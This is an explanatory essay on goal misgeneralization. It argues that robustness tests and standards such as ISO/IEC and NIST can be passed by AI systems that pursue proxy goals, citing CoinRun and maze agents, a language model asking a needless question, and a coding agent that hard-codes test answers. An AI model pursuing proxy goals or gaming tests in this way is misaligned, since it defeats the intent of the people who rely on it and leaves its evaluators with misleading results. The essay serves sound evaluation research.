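# Why Steady Performance Under Distribution Shift Does Not Show That a Model's Goals Carry Over

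## What does it mean for performance, or a goal, to carry over to a new setting?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback during training was correct. Robustness is, roughly, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. Engineers usually test for it by changing the conditions and checking whether the system's score holds steady. A steady score is evidence that the system works under the conditions they tried. How much evidence it provides about the goal the system will pursue under untested conditions is a separate question, and everyday speech does not distinguish several of the terms needed to discuss it.

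### Training, deployment and shift

Much of the research on goal misgeneralization comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how it acts. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to increase the reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. A learned policy is usually encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, and people can't determine the rule just by reading them. Deployment is the use of the finished system outside training. These terms also apply to a chatbot, which observes the conversation so far and acts by producing the next piece of text.

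Distribution shift is a change between settings in the situations a model meets or in how those situations work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of change with an AI weather reporter that learns to answer questions about the weather from reports in which the temperature averages 10°C. Its developers might then give it reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C but the instruments work as before. Or the wind gauge at the station might jam, so that every report reads "no wind" whatever the weather. A reporter that had only learned to copy its instruments would still do well in the hotter countries, but it would give wrong answers about the wind once the gauge jammed.

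Performance parity means that a model's score in changed conditions equals its original score within a stated tolerance. If the reporter gets 94% of its answers right in cool countries and 93% in hot ones, and the testers allow a gap of two points, it has parity. This result is an observation about hot countries. Certifying something means giving adequate grounds for a claim about settings that nobody tested, such as stations with broken gauges, and this also requires an assumption about how the tested and untested settings resemble each other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that researchers seldom state such assumptions. The literature they surveyed consisted mostly of "threats", or ways that applying a result to a new setting may go wrong, with very little on "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result may be applied there. They thought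 the reason was partly social, because researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite attack when they state an assumption.

### Goals without inner thoughts

In ordinary speech, a goal is something in the mind. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly describes the goal of running the Boston marathon as a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. Whether a neural network has such states is a hard question, and most work on misgeneralization avoids it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues defined a system's behavioural objective as the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the system's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They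 distinguished this from any objective that the system might represent internally and use to search for good actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues say that a goal fits a model in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there. Their definition also doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

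Here, a system's "goal" means the aim that best explains its behavior, whatever goes on inside it. This definition is enough because a wrong goal causes harm through the system's actions. A delivery robot that navigates competently to the wrong address has failed its customer, whether or not it has anything like a desire.

The definition can look too generous. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. Such a goal is useless because it predicts nothing that was not already known, and usefulness for prediction is the test that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned into a number. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In their example a mouse stands between two spots, one of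 which holds cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" earns an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores zero. (Oddly, a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, since the measure captures only how far the cheese accounts for the movement.)

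Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such measure is objective. The mouse could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each description fits, and whoever builds the formal model chooses among them. The objection is fair, but it matters less here than it might seem, because a designer who worries about misgeneralization only needs to know whether the intended goal, meaning what the designers want the system to bring about, still fits the behaviour when the setting changes. That does not require the one true description of the system's goal. The objection does show that designers have to describe the intended goal precisely enough to say what would count as success in the new setting, and often they have not.

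### Three claims about a taxi driver

A taxi driver always takes the fastest route. Fares are fixed, so quick trips please the passengers and also let the driver earn more by fitting more trips into a day. Then a toll road opens, and its operator pays drivers a commission for using it. From then on, the driver takes it whenever it leads anywhere near the destination.

Someone who wants to know whether the driver's good record still holds could mean any of these:

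- *Accuracy carries over.* The driver still judges correctly which route is fastest.
- *Good behaviour carries over.* The driver still takes the fastest route.
- *The goal carries over.* Getting passengers there quickly is still what best explains the driver's choices, including the choices the driver would make in traffic that has not yet arisen.

On a day when the old bridge is ten minutes quicker, the driver may know this and still take the toll road. In that case the driver's accuracy has carried over, but the good behaviour has not. An exam on the street map would not reveal the problem, because it tests only what the driver knows and not how the driver acts on it.

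The problem is harder to detect in the toll road's first month, when the road is nearly empty and is the fastest way on every trip. An inspector timing the trips would find no change in the driver's record, and the commission explains that record as well as concern for the passengers does. The difference appears only when the toll road fills up and the driver stays on it. A check on that day would be a distinguishing test, one in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different actions. A goal can also carry over when performance does not. For example, a driver devoted to the passengers may get lost after the city reverses its one-way streets.

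"Carry over" is a slightly misleading phrase for goals, because the driver may not have changed at all when the road opened. Perhaps the driver always wanted income, and speed was the way to get it. Income was then a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in the old setting but can differ from it elsewhere, and the agreement between the two did not carry over.

### Two dimensions of robustness

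Hubinger and colleagues warned that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not. In their toy example, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same rewards in training whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object.

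Vladimir Mikulik (2019) generalized from this in *2-D Robustness*, a note that came out of joint work on the Hubinger report. People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the gap between a system's score on the training distribution and its score off it. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". An agent that blunders into walls and an agent that races to the red objects both reach no doors, so a single score doesn't distinguish them, although only the second has kept its skill. More robustness is therefore not always better, since the owners of a system with the wrong objective may prefer that it get thoroughly confused in new situations.

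A single score that does not fall also leaves out information about the agent's goal. Suppose the testers enlarge the mazes and repaint the walls but leave the doors red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will both reach every door. Their navigation skill has carried over to the new mazes, but the testers have learned nothing about whether either agent's goal carries over.

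Later formal definitions place goal misgeneralization in settings where the score drops. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as misgeneralizing when it earns low reward in a new environment but its behavior there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of an unoptimized device. Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it would perform well after a little tuning. By either definition, a model whose score stays steady has not misgeneralized in the test setting, provided that the score measures the intended goal. The model could still misgeneralize in another setting, where pursuing a proxy no longer achieves that goal.

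Not everyone accepts that behaviour divides cleanly into skill and goal. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked why an image classifier that mislabels a panda should count as lacking a capability, when one could equally say that it failed at the objective of classifying pandas. Another pointed out that incompetence can look like a strange goal: if someone assumes that a robot with a poor planning algorithm plans perfectly, and infers its reward from its movements, the inferred reward will differ from the one the programmers put in. The same commenter noted that people usually have more evidence than the raw behaviour, and can for example fine-tune or re-prompt a model to find out whether it had the skill all along. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint,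 but finds it hard to separate the two in agents that set their own targets, because an agent's judgement of whether a target is worth pursuing depends partly on its understanding of whether it can reach it. Mikulik acknowledged from the start that neither axis had an obvious measure. The two axes help to separate the question of whether a skill carries over from the question of whether a goal does, but they don't provide a way to answer the second.

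### Causal diagrams and the do-notation

To argue about how a system would perform in another setting, we have to specify what produces its score and which parts of that process may change. The usual tool is a causal diagram, which is a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, so changing the first while holding the others fixed can change the second. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that determines its value given its causes. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. A missing arrow represents the claim that one variable has no direct influence on another.

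The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with three variables. On 20% of days a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 10%. Bananas do not cause migraines, so the diagram is

banana ← potassium deficiency → migraine

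Anyone who only observes Cheryl will suspect that bananas cause her migraines. She eats a banana on about 26 days in 100, and she has the deficiency on 18 of those days. The probability of a migraine given that she has eaten a banana, P(migraine | banana), is therefore about 65%, compared with 12% on days without one.

Now suppose a colleague gives Cheryl a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level, and makes sure she eats it. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, overriding the usual mechanism for that variable and leaving the others alone. On the diagram, the arrow into "banana" disappears. The resulting probability of a migraine, written P(migraine | do(banana)), is 26%, the same as Cheryl's overall rate, because eating a banana no longer indicates anything about her potassium. This works only if the outside influence is independent of her potassium level.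 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out, if an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, though it doesn't cause them.

Friedl and colleagues represent distribution shifts as interventions too, but these may give a variable a new spread of values instead of one fixed value. In Cheryl's case, the effect of a shift on performance depends on which mechanism it changes. A forecaster who predicts a migraine exactly when Cheryl eats a banana is right on 82% of days. If the deficiency becomes more common and strikes on half of all days, the forecast is still right on 82% of them, because the rule does equally well on days with and without the deficiency. This is exact performance parity under a genuine distribution shift. But if the deficiency goes back to one day in five and the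 colleague starts bringing bananas, the same rule predicts a migraine every day and is right on only 26%. Further tests at other rates of deficiency would still have given 82%, because they would not have changed the arrow from potassium to bananas, on which the rule depends.

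## What do technical standards mean by a robust AI system?

Companies that want to show that an AI system is robust usually turn to a standard, a published document that sets terms, requirements or test methods for an industry. Much of the vocabulary for AI comes from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The committee's documents and the main American framework both define robustness in terms of performance. The definitions differ mainly in how many circumstances the system must maintain its performance under.

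### The definitions

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (TR 24029-1, 2021) defines a robust AI system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, although the definition also covers hardware failure and other circumstances. The draft of Part 3 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) uses the same wording and takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's general vocabulary for AI.

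Software engineers typically use "performance" to mean how fast and efficiently a program runs, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the qualities of AI systems, uses the more precise term "functional correctness", which means, roughly, that the outputs are right. According to arc42, a website that collects definitions of software quality, the standard defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". The standard had to modify the older software definition of functional correctness because, in a passage that arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". So a robust system may make mistakes, as long as it doesn't make them much more often when circumstances change.

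The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a milder definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows from another ISO/IEC document, TS 5723, which defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST is revising the framework.

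Taken literally, the ISO/IEC definition covers "any" circumstances, and nobody can test them all, so no amount of testing could show that a system meets it. If a system has a high score and the score measures the intended goal, meeting this definition would also rule out goal misgeneralization everywhere. The TS 5723 definition is much easier to satisfy because it requires only "a variety of" circumstances, which a tester can pick and try, but the result then depends on the tester's choice. ISO/IEC's own test methods also use chosen circumstances, so a system can pass an ISO/IEC test without anyone having shown that it meets the ISO/IEC definition.

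### The AI Act and its unfinished standard

European Union law requires some AI systems to be robust. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which can include systems for health care, education and law enforcement. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), Article 15 of the Act requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, the provider must also limit the risk that feedback loops will bias its outputs. The Act doesn't give a metric or a threshold for these requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* finds robustness just as underspecified in the EU's Code of Practice.

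The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal publishes the standard's reference. A future robustness standard will therefore largely determine what "robust" means in practice for companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe.

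That standard is at an early stage. A joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC had planned to cover accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of a document called prEN 18229, and in February ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission. By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and listed no part on accuracy or robustness. A separate Part 5 on robustness began on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards institute's project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and DIN gives the same starting date for a Part 4 on accuracy. (The catalogues haven't all caught up. One DIN entry still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" for Part 2, above an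 abstract about transparency.)

Meanwhile, providers can use the international documents. Europe has adopted the 2021 ISO/IEC report, but Tamponi and colleagues call it "highly generic". It gives an overview of test methods without specifying which results are good enough. The draft Part 3 is more detailed. Its final ballot was due to run until late April 2026, according to ETUC.

### How a robustness test runs

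Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robust" means little until someone has specified robustness *of what* and *to what*. The first is the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. In one of their examples, a filter for children's videos should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it also blocks some harmless videos, so its testers would measure precision, the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless. A shop with a shoplifter detector may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves, so its testers would measure recall, the share of shoplifters that the system detects.

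Robustness *to what* refers to the perturbations, which are the changes in the input or surroundings that the system has to withstand. Which perturbations matter also depends on the use. Deliberate attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

Once the testers have settled both, the basic test is simple. Suppose a company has an assistant that books flights for its staff. An employee types in a request, a booking site returns a list of flights, and the assistant is supposed to buy the cheapest one that fits. A test along the lines of ISO/IEC's draft might go like this:

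1. The testers choose a metric, in this case the share of requests for which the assistant buys the cheapest suitable flight.
2. They measure a baseline. On 1,000 ordinary requests the assistant gets 950 right, or 95%.
3. They choose perturbations that the assistant is likely to meet, such as typing errors in the request and prices in a foreign currency.
4. They set a tolerance before running the perturbed tests. Here they will accept a drop of up to three percentage points.
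5. They compare. The assistant scores 94% with typing errors, 94.5% with foreign prices and 93% with both at once. The largest drop is two points, so it passes.

The draft requires testers to describe the domain in which the system will work, justify their thresholds, measure each perturbation separately where possible, and try meaningful combinations. Setting the tolerance in advance matters because a team that has already seen a four-point drop may choose a five-point tolerance so that the system passes.

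The 2021 report has a similar workflow with a loop at the end. If a system fails, the testers return to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This is reasonable when the first test was badly designed, but it weakens the protection of setting a threshold in advance, because a team that may revise its metrics after each failure has a good chance of eventually passing. The draft's requirement for written justifications at least leaves a record of such changes.

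A perturbation can fall inside or outside a system's intended domain. ISO/IEC's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone are unusual conditions within its domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testers may still try Austrian German so that users know what to expect, but this doesn't imply that the system was designed for it. A change in the mix of speakers can also be a perturbation. If the recogniser works better for one sex and the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women, its average score will change when 80% of the speakers are men.

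The draft also describes a more direct test than comparing average scores. Testers alter an input in a way that shouldn't matter, for instance by swapping two neighbouring letters, and count how often the output changes. They don't need to know the right answer, only that it should stay the same.

### What proofs and samples add

If the flight test above used a separate sample of 1,000 requests for each condition, the measured two-point drop has a margin of error of about two points either way at the 95% confidence level. The true drop could easily be three and a half points, which is more than the company allows. With 10,000 requests in each condition, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points, and the same result would be good evidence that the true drop is under three points.

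The statistical methods in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3 are based on sampling. Besides measuring drops in performance, testers can estimate how likely the system is to violate a given requirement and compare this probability with a limit they set beforehand. Some of these methods search specifically for rare failures that an ordinary sample of requests might miss. Such methods can find counterexamples anywhere in the space of possible inputs, but they can't guarantee that none remain.

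Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods, which can, within limits, prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region. One such property is stability, which means that the output stays the same throughout the region. For the booking assistant, engineers might take one list of flights and try to prove that the assistant's choice stays the same for every combination of price changes of up to €1 each. A successful proof would cover even the combinations that a test sample would miss.

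To get this certainty, engineers have to specify in advance exactly how the system should respond. ISO/IEC's draft describes formal methods as suited to conditions that vary "locally". Statistical methods cover a wider range of conditions and sometimes leave the expected response implicit in the test data. The draft presents the two as complementary, which seems right, but Tamponi and colleagues' questions apply to both. However rigorous, a proof that the output is stable under small price changes shows only that this output is robust to those changes.

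### Two assistants with the same scores

The company's test result is consistent with more than one policy. Assistant A compares prices and buys the cheapest suitable flight, while Assistant B buys the first suitable flight on the list. The booking site happens to sort flights by price, lowest first, so the two assistants always make the same purchase. They also misread the same requests, so they make the same mistakes.

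Then the site starts selling its top position to airlines. Every list now begins with a sponsored flight that suits the employee but costs more than another suitable flight further down.

| Condition | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95% | 95% |
| Typing errors | 94% | 94% |
| Foreign prices | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Typing errors and foreign prices | 93% | 93% |
| Sponsored flight at the top | 95% | 0% |

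The company can't tell from the first four rows which assistant it has. Testing 10,000 or ten million requests per row would make the percentages more precise, but they would still be the same for both assistants. The stability proof may not help either, because if the flights on the list are more than €2 apart, price changes of up to €1 leave them in the same order and neither assistant changes its choice.

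Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, put the general point in terms of identification. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be some property of the policy that people care about, such as which strategy it follows. If there are two policies with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then M does not identify φ. Someone who knows only the score can't work out the property, because the same score is compatible with two different answers. M can also be a whole list of scores, like the first four rows of the table. Cherep and colleagues point out that two policies may agree on every item of such a list and still differ in strategy.

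The argument is hard to dispute but limited. It requires only that such a pair of policies exist, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the unwanted one. If the company could rule out every policy like B, the same four scores would be enough to settle which assistant it had, but the argument shows that the grounds for ruling them out have to come from somewhere other than the scores.

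Pairs like this also occur in real experiments. Cherep and colleagues describe work by Seyde and others, who restricted the controllers of simulated robots so that each motor could only be fully on or fully off. These controllers earned as much reward on standard benchmarks as conventional ones, although such jerky movements could damage a physical machine. Raffin and others compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned policies got much worse and the oscillators kept working. Neither case involves a wrong goal, but both show that policies with similar scores can work differently, and that the difference can matter a great deal once conditions change.

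The booking company's metric, whether an assistant picks the cheapest suitable flight, measures exactly what the company wants. Its test fails to separate the assistants because every list in it was in order of price. A bad metric is a fair explanation for some of Cherep and colleagues' own scenarios, though. In one, a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, which was never quite what the developers wanted, and it hard-codes answers for the test cases instead of fixing the bug.

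Cherep and colleagues propose adding a behavioural test, a further measure of what an agent does that differs whenever the property differs. For the booking assistant, testers could shuffle the lists. Assistant A would keep choosing the same flights, but assistant B would not. ISO/IEC's draft already contains this method, since swapping letters in a request is the same kind of test. The method would also detect assistant B if testers listed sponsored flights as a perturbation and measured them separately, as the draft requires where possible. It therefore depends on someone thinking of the right perturbation.

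Mixing the cases together would be worse, because a tolerance that makes sense for random mistakes can hide a small number of systematic ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 lists in a perturbed test have a sponsored flight at the top, nothing else has changed, and the testers look only at the overall score. Assistant B would get about 931 requests right, a drop of 1.9 points, and would pass. It could buy the more expensive flight at every opportunity and stay within the three-point tolerance, as long as sponsored lists made up no more than about 3% of the test.

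### What a pass allows people to claim

These definitions don't mention goals. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system whose performance drops by less than the threshold counts as robust "along that property", meaning the one the testers chose to assess. The 2021 report likewise defines validation as confirmation that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It is useful to know that the assistant's accuracy fell by no more than three points with typing errors and foreign prices, and a company buying the assistant would be right to ask for that result. But it would be a mistake to shorten the result to "the assistant is robust" and then take that to mean the assistant will go on trying to save the company money.

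Parts of the standards also go beyond average scores. Under the ISO/IEC draft, operators regularly collect new data once a system is in use, to check that it still works in the domain where they validated it. For the booking company, this would probably reveal the sponsored flights, though only after the assistant had bought some. The draft also allows for robustness that comes from the organisation around a system. A system that detects an unfamiliar situation and hands over to a human operator can count as part of a robust arrangement, even if it couldn't have handled the situation alone.

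NIST comes closest to addressing how a system behaves in situations it can't handle well. Its framework calls for a system both to perform well in its expected uses and to minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. A steady score doesn't show that a system does the second, because the score depends on how many mistakes the system makes, not on how serious they are. The booking assistant might make as many errors with foreign prices as on ordinary requests, but the ordinary errors might cost a few euros each, while the others result in non-refundable tickets to the wrong country. NIST also wants accuracy measures to demonstrate external validity, meaning that they hold beyond the training conditions. The chapter doesn't explain how to demonstrate this for a setting nobody expected.

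ISO/IEC's draft has testers start from a system's intended domain and work out which perturbations to expect. Engineers can make a decent list for a speech recogniser, including background noise, bad microphones and rare words, but this is harder for a general-purpose assistant because its domain is not clearly defined. Even a long list of noise, typing errors and odd formats may contain few cases in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different actions, because testers were looking for conditions that make the task harder.

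## How can a model keep its skills and its score while pursuing the wrong goal?

Researchers have trained real systems that behave much like the imaginary assistant B. Langosco and colleagues gave the first such demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents in video games where a proxy goal worked as well as the intended one, then changed the games so that it no longer did. Most of the games came from Procgen, a set of simple games in which a program generates the levels. With so many levels, an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. It has to learn general skills such as running, jumping and finding its way, and these may survive a change that separates the proxy from the intended goal.

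### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches what the designers want. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels the agent had become good at getting there. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past it, still dodging enemies, and carried on to the end of the level.

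An agent that ignores coins will still collect a few that lie in its path as it runs to the right. As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted them somewhat. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

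A goal of reaching the wall would also explain this behaviour, because the coin had always been beside one. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "run right" as the goal.

The agent's network has a second output, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different proxies, and anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

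Agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position was randomised in just 2% of the training levels, and randomising it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues got the intended behaviour by varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level.

The 2% figure does not hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar games in which a mouse explores a maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and standard training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In another game, about 1% was enough.

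They also prove that including a small share of levels with the coin or cheese out of its usual place may not be enough to prevent the wrong goal. Suppose the reward for a level runs from 0 to 1 and these levels make up 1% of training. An agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn. Some newer training methods deliberately search for the rare levels.

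### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with a different kind of proxy. In the first maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved it after training, the agent still went to the corner. They also varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

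In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent has the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to reach lines rather than yellow things.

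Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, which could have favoured the gem. After they redrew the objects to remove this problem, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line.

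Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line. Others still preferred the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green, so an agent that had learned to find its target in the green channel would also go for a green line. This is the likely explanation, but it is incomplete because some agents didn't fit the pattern. Still, "it likes yellow" probably misdescribed many of these agents' goals, and a tester who thought only in terms of colours and shapes could easily have missed the right description.

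In the last game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is useful only up to a point. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the corner of the screen.

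### The wrong guide and the needless question

All of these games were designed to bring out a wrong goal, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues add a case that was not designed to produce one. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order that it wasn't told. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent lost skill and got stuck, but its score fell far less.

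Their other case involves a language model and no reward. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, two values were missing and the computer asked the user for both before it answered. Gopher then asked the right questions when one or three values were missing. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Gopher would have done well on a test of new expressions with one, two or three missing values. The problem appeared only when no values were missing, and a tester looking for hard cases might leave out such easy expressions.

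### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

The difference between following the anti-expert and getting stuck is obvious on video. To state it formally, Langosco and colleagues used a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A device is a system that we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, like a thermostat that switches on below 18°C, while an agent is one that we describe by what it optimizes. Given a record of a system's behaviour, we can work out which kind of description makes that behaviour more probable.

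Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of one run. For each possible goal R, let p(τ | R) be the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ, and let η(R) be the probability that one assigns to R before seeing any behaviour. The agent mixture averages over all the goals:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R).

The device mixture does the same for every fixed rule d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

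A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward in the test and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular goal R given a trajectory τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each square a walker could reach was a possible goal. They wrote rules to generate four types of trajectory instead of training a model.

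| Type of trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: walks to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal: the goal has moved, but it walks to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost skill: starts in a new place and wanders at random unless it meets its old path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

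Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The calculation clearly identifies the lost skill, but it gives the wrong-goal walker and the robust walker the same value, 0.9999, because both are clearly heading to a particular place. Only the reward distinguishes them. The first two rows come from the same policy, which always walks to the old square and earns full reward as long as the goal stays there.

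Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method has practical limits. It is hard to say in advance how probable each goal is, and the sums become impossible to compute for large environments. For a chatbot, nobody can list all the possible goals. The definition is more useful for clarifying what "it has the wrong goal" means than for testing a commercial product.

They also name two conditions that must hold before this failure can occur. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent performs badly in new settings. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is simpler for the network to detect or gives more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. The first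 condition is a problem for anyone who relies on robustness tests, since those tests measure robust skills.

### A robustness test that the agent passes

Suppose a team that has never moved the coin wants to know whether the CoinRun agent is robust. It runs a test like the one in ISO/IEC's draft, with new level layouts, background textures and enemy types, and accepts a drop of up to five percentage points. The numbers in this table are invented.

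| Test | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| New layouts | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| New textures | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| New enemies | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| All three changes | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| *Coin in a random place* | *38%* | *57%* | *5%* |

The team runs only the first five rows. The score never drops by more than four points, so the agent passes, which is a real achievement because many agents would have fallen into the first unfamiliar pit. When someone then moves the coin, the score falls by 57 points, even though the agent dies or gets stuck no more often than it did on the original levels. The 38% of coins it still collects happened to lie in its path.

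The tests that the agent passed changed the layout, the textures and the enemies, but not the mechanism that places the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In every level of the first five rows, reaching that end therefore meant getting the coin. Cheryl's migraine forecast likewise held up at every rate of potassium deficiency, but it failed when her colleague started bringing bananas.

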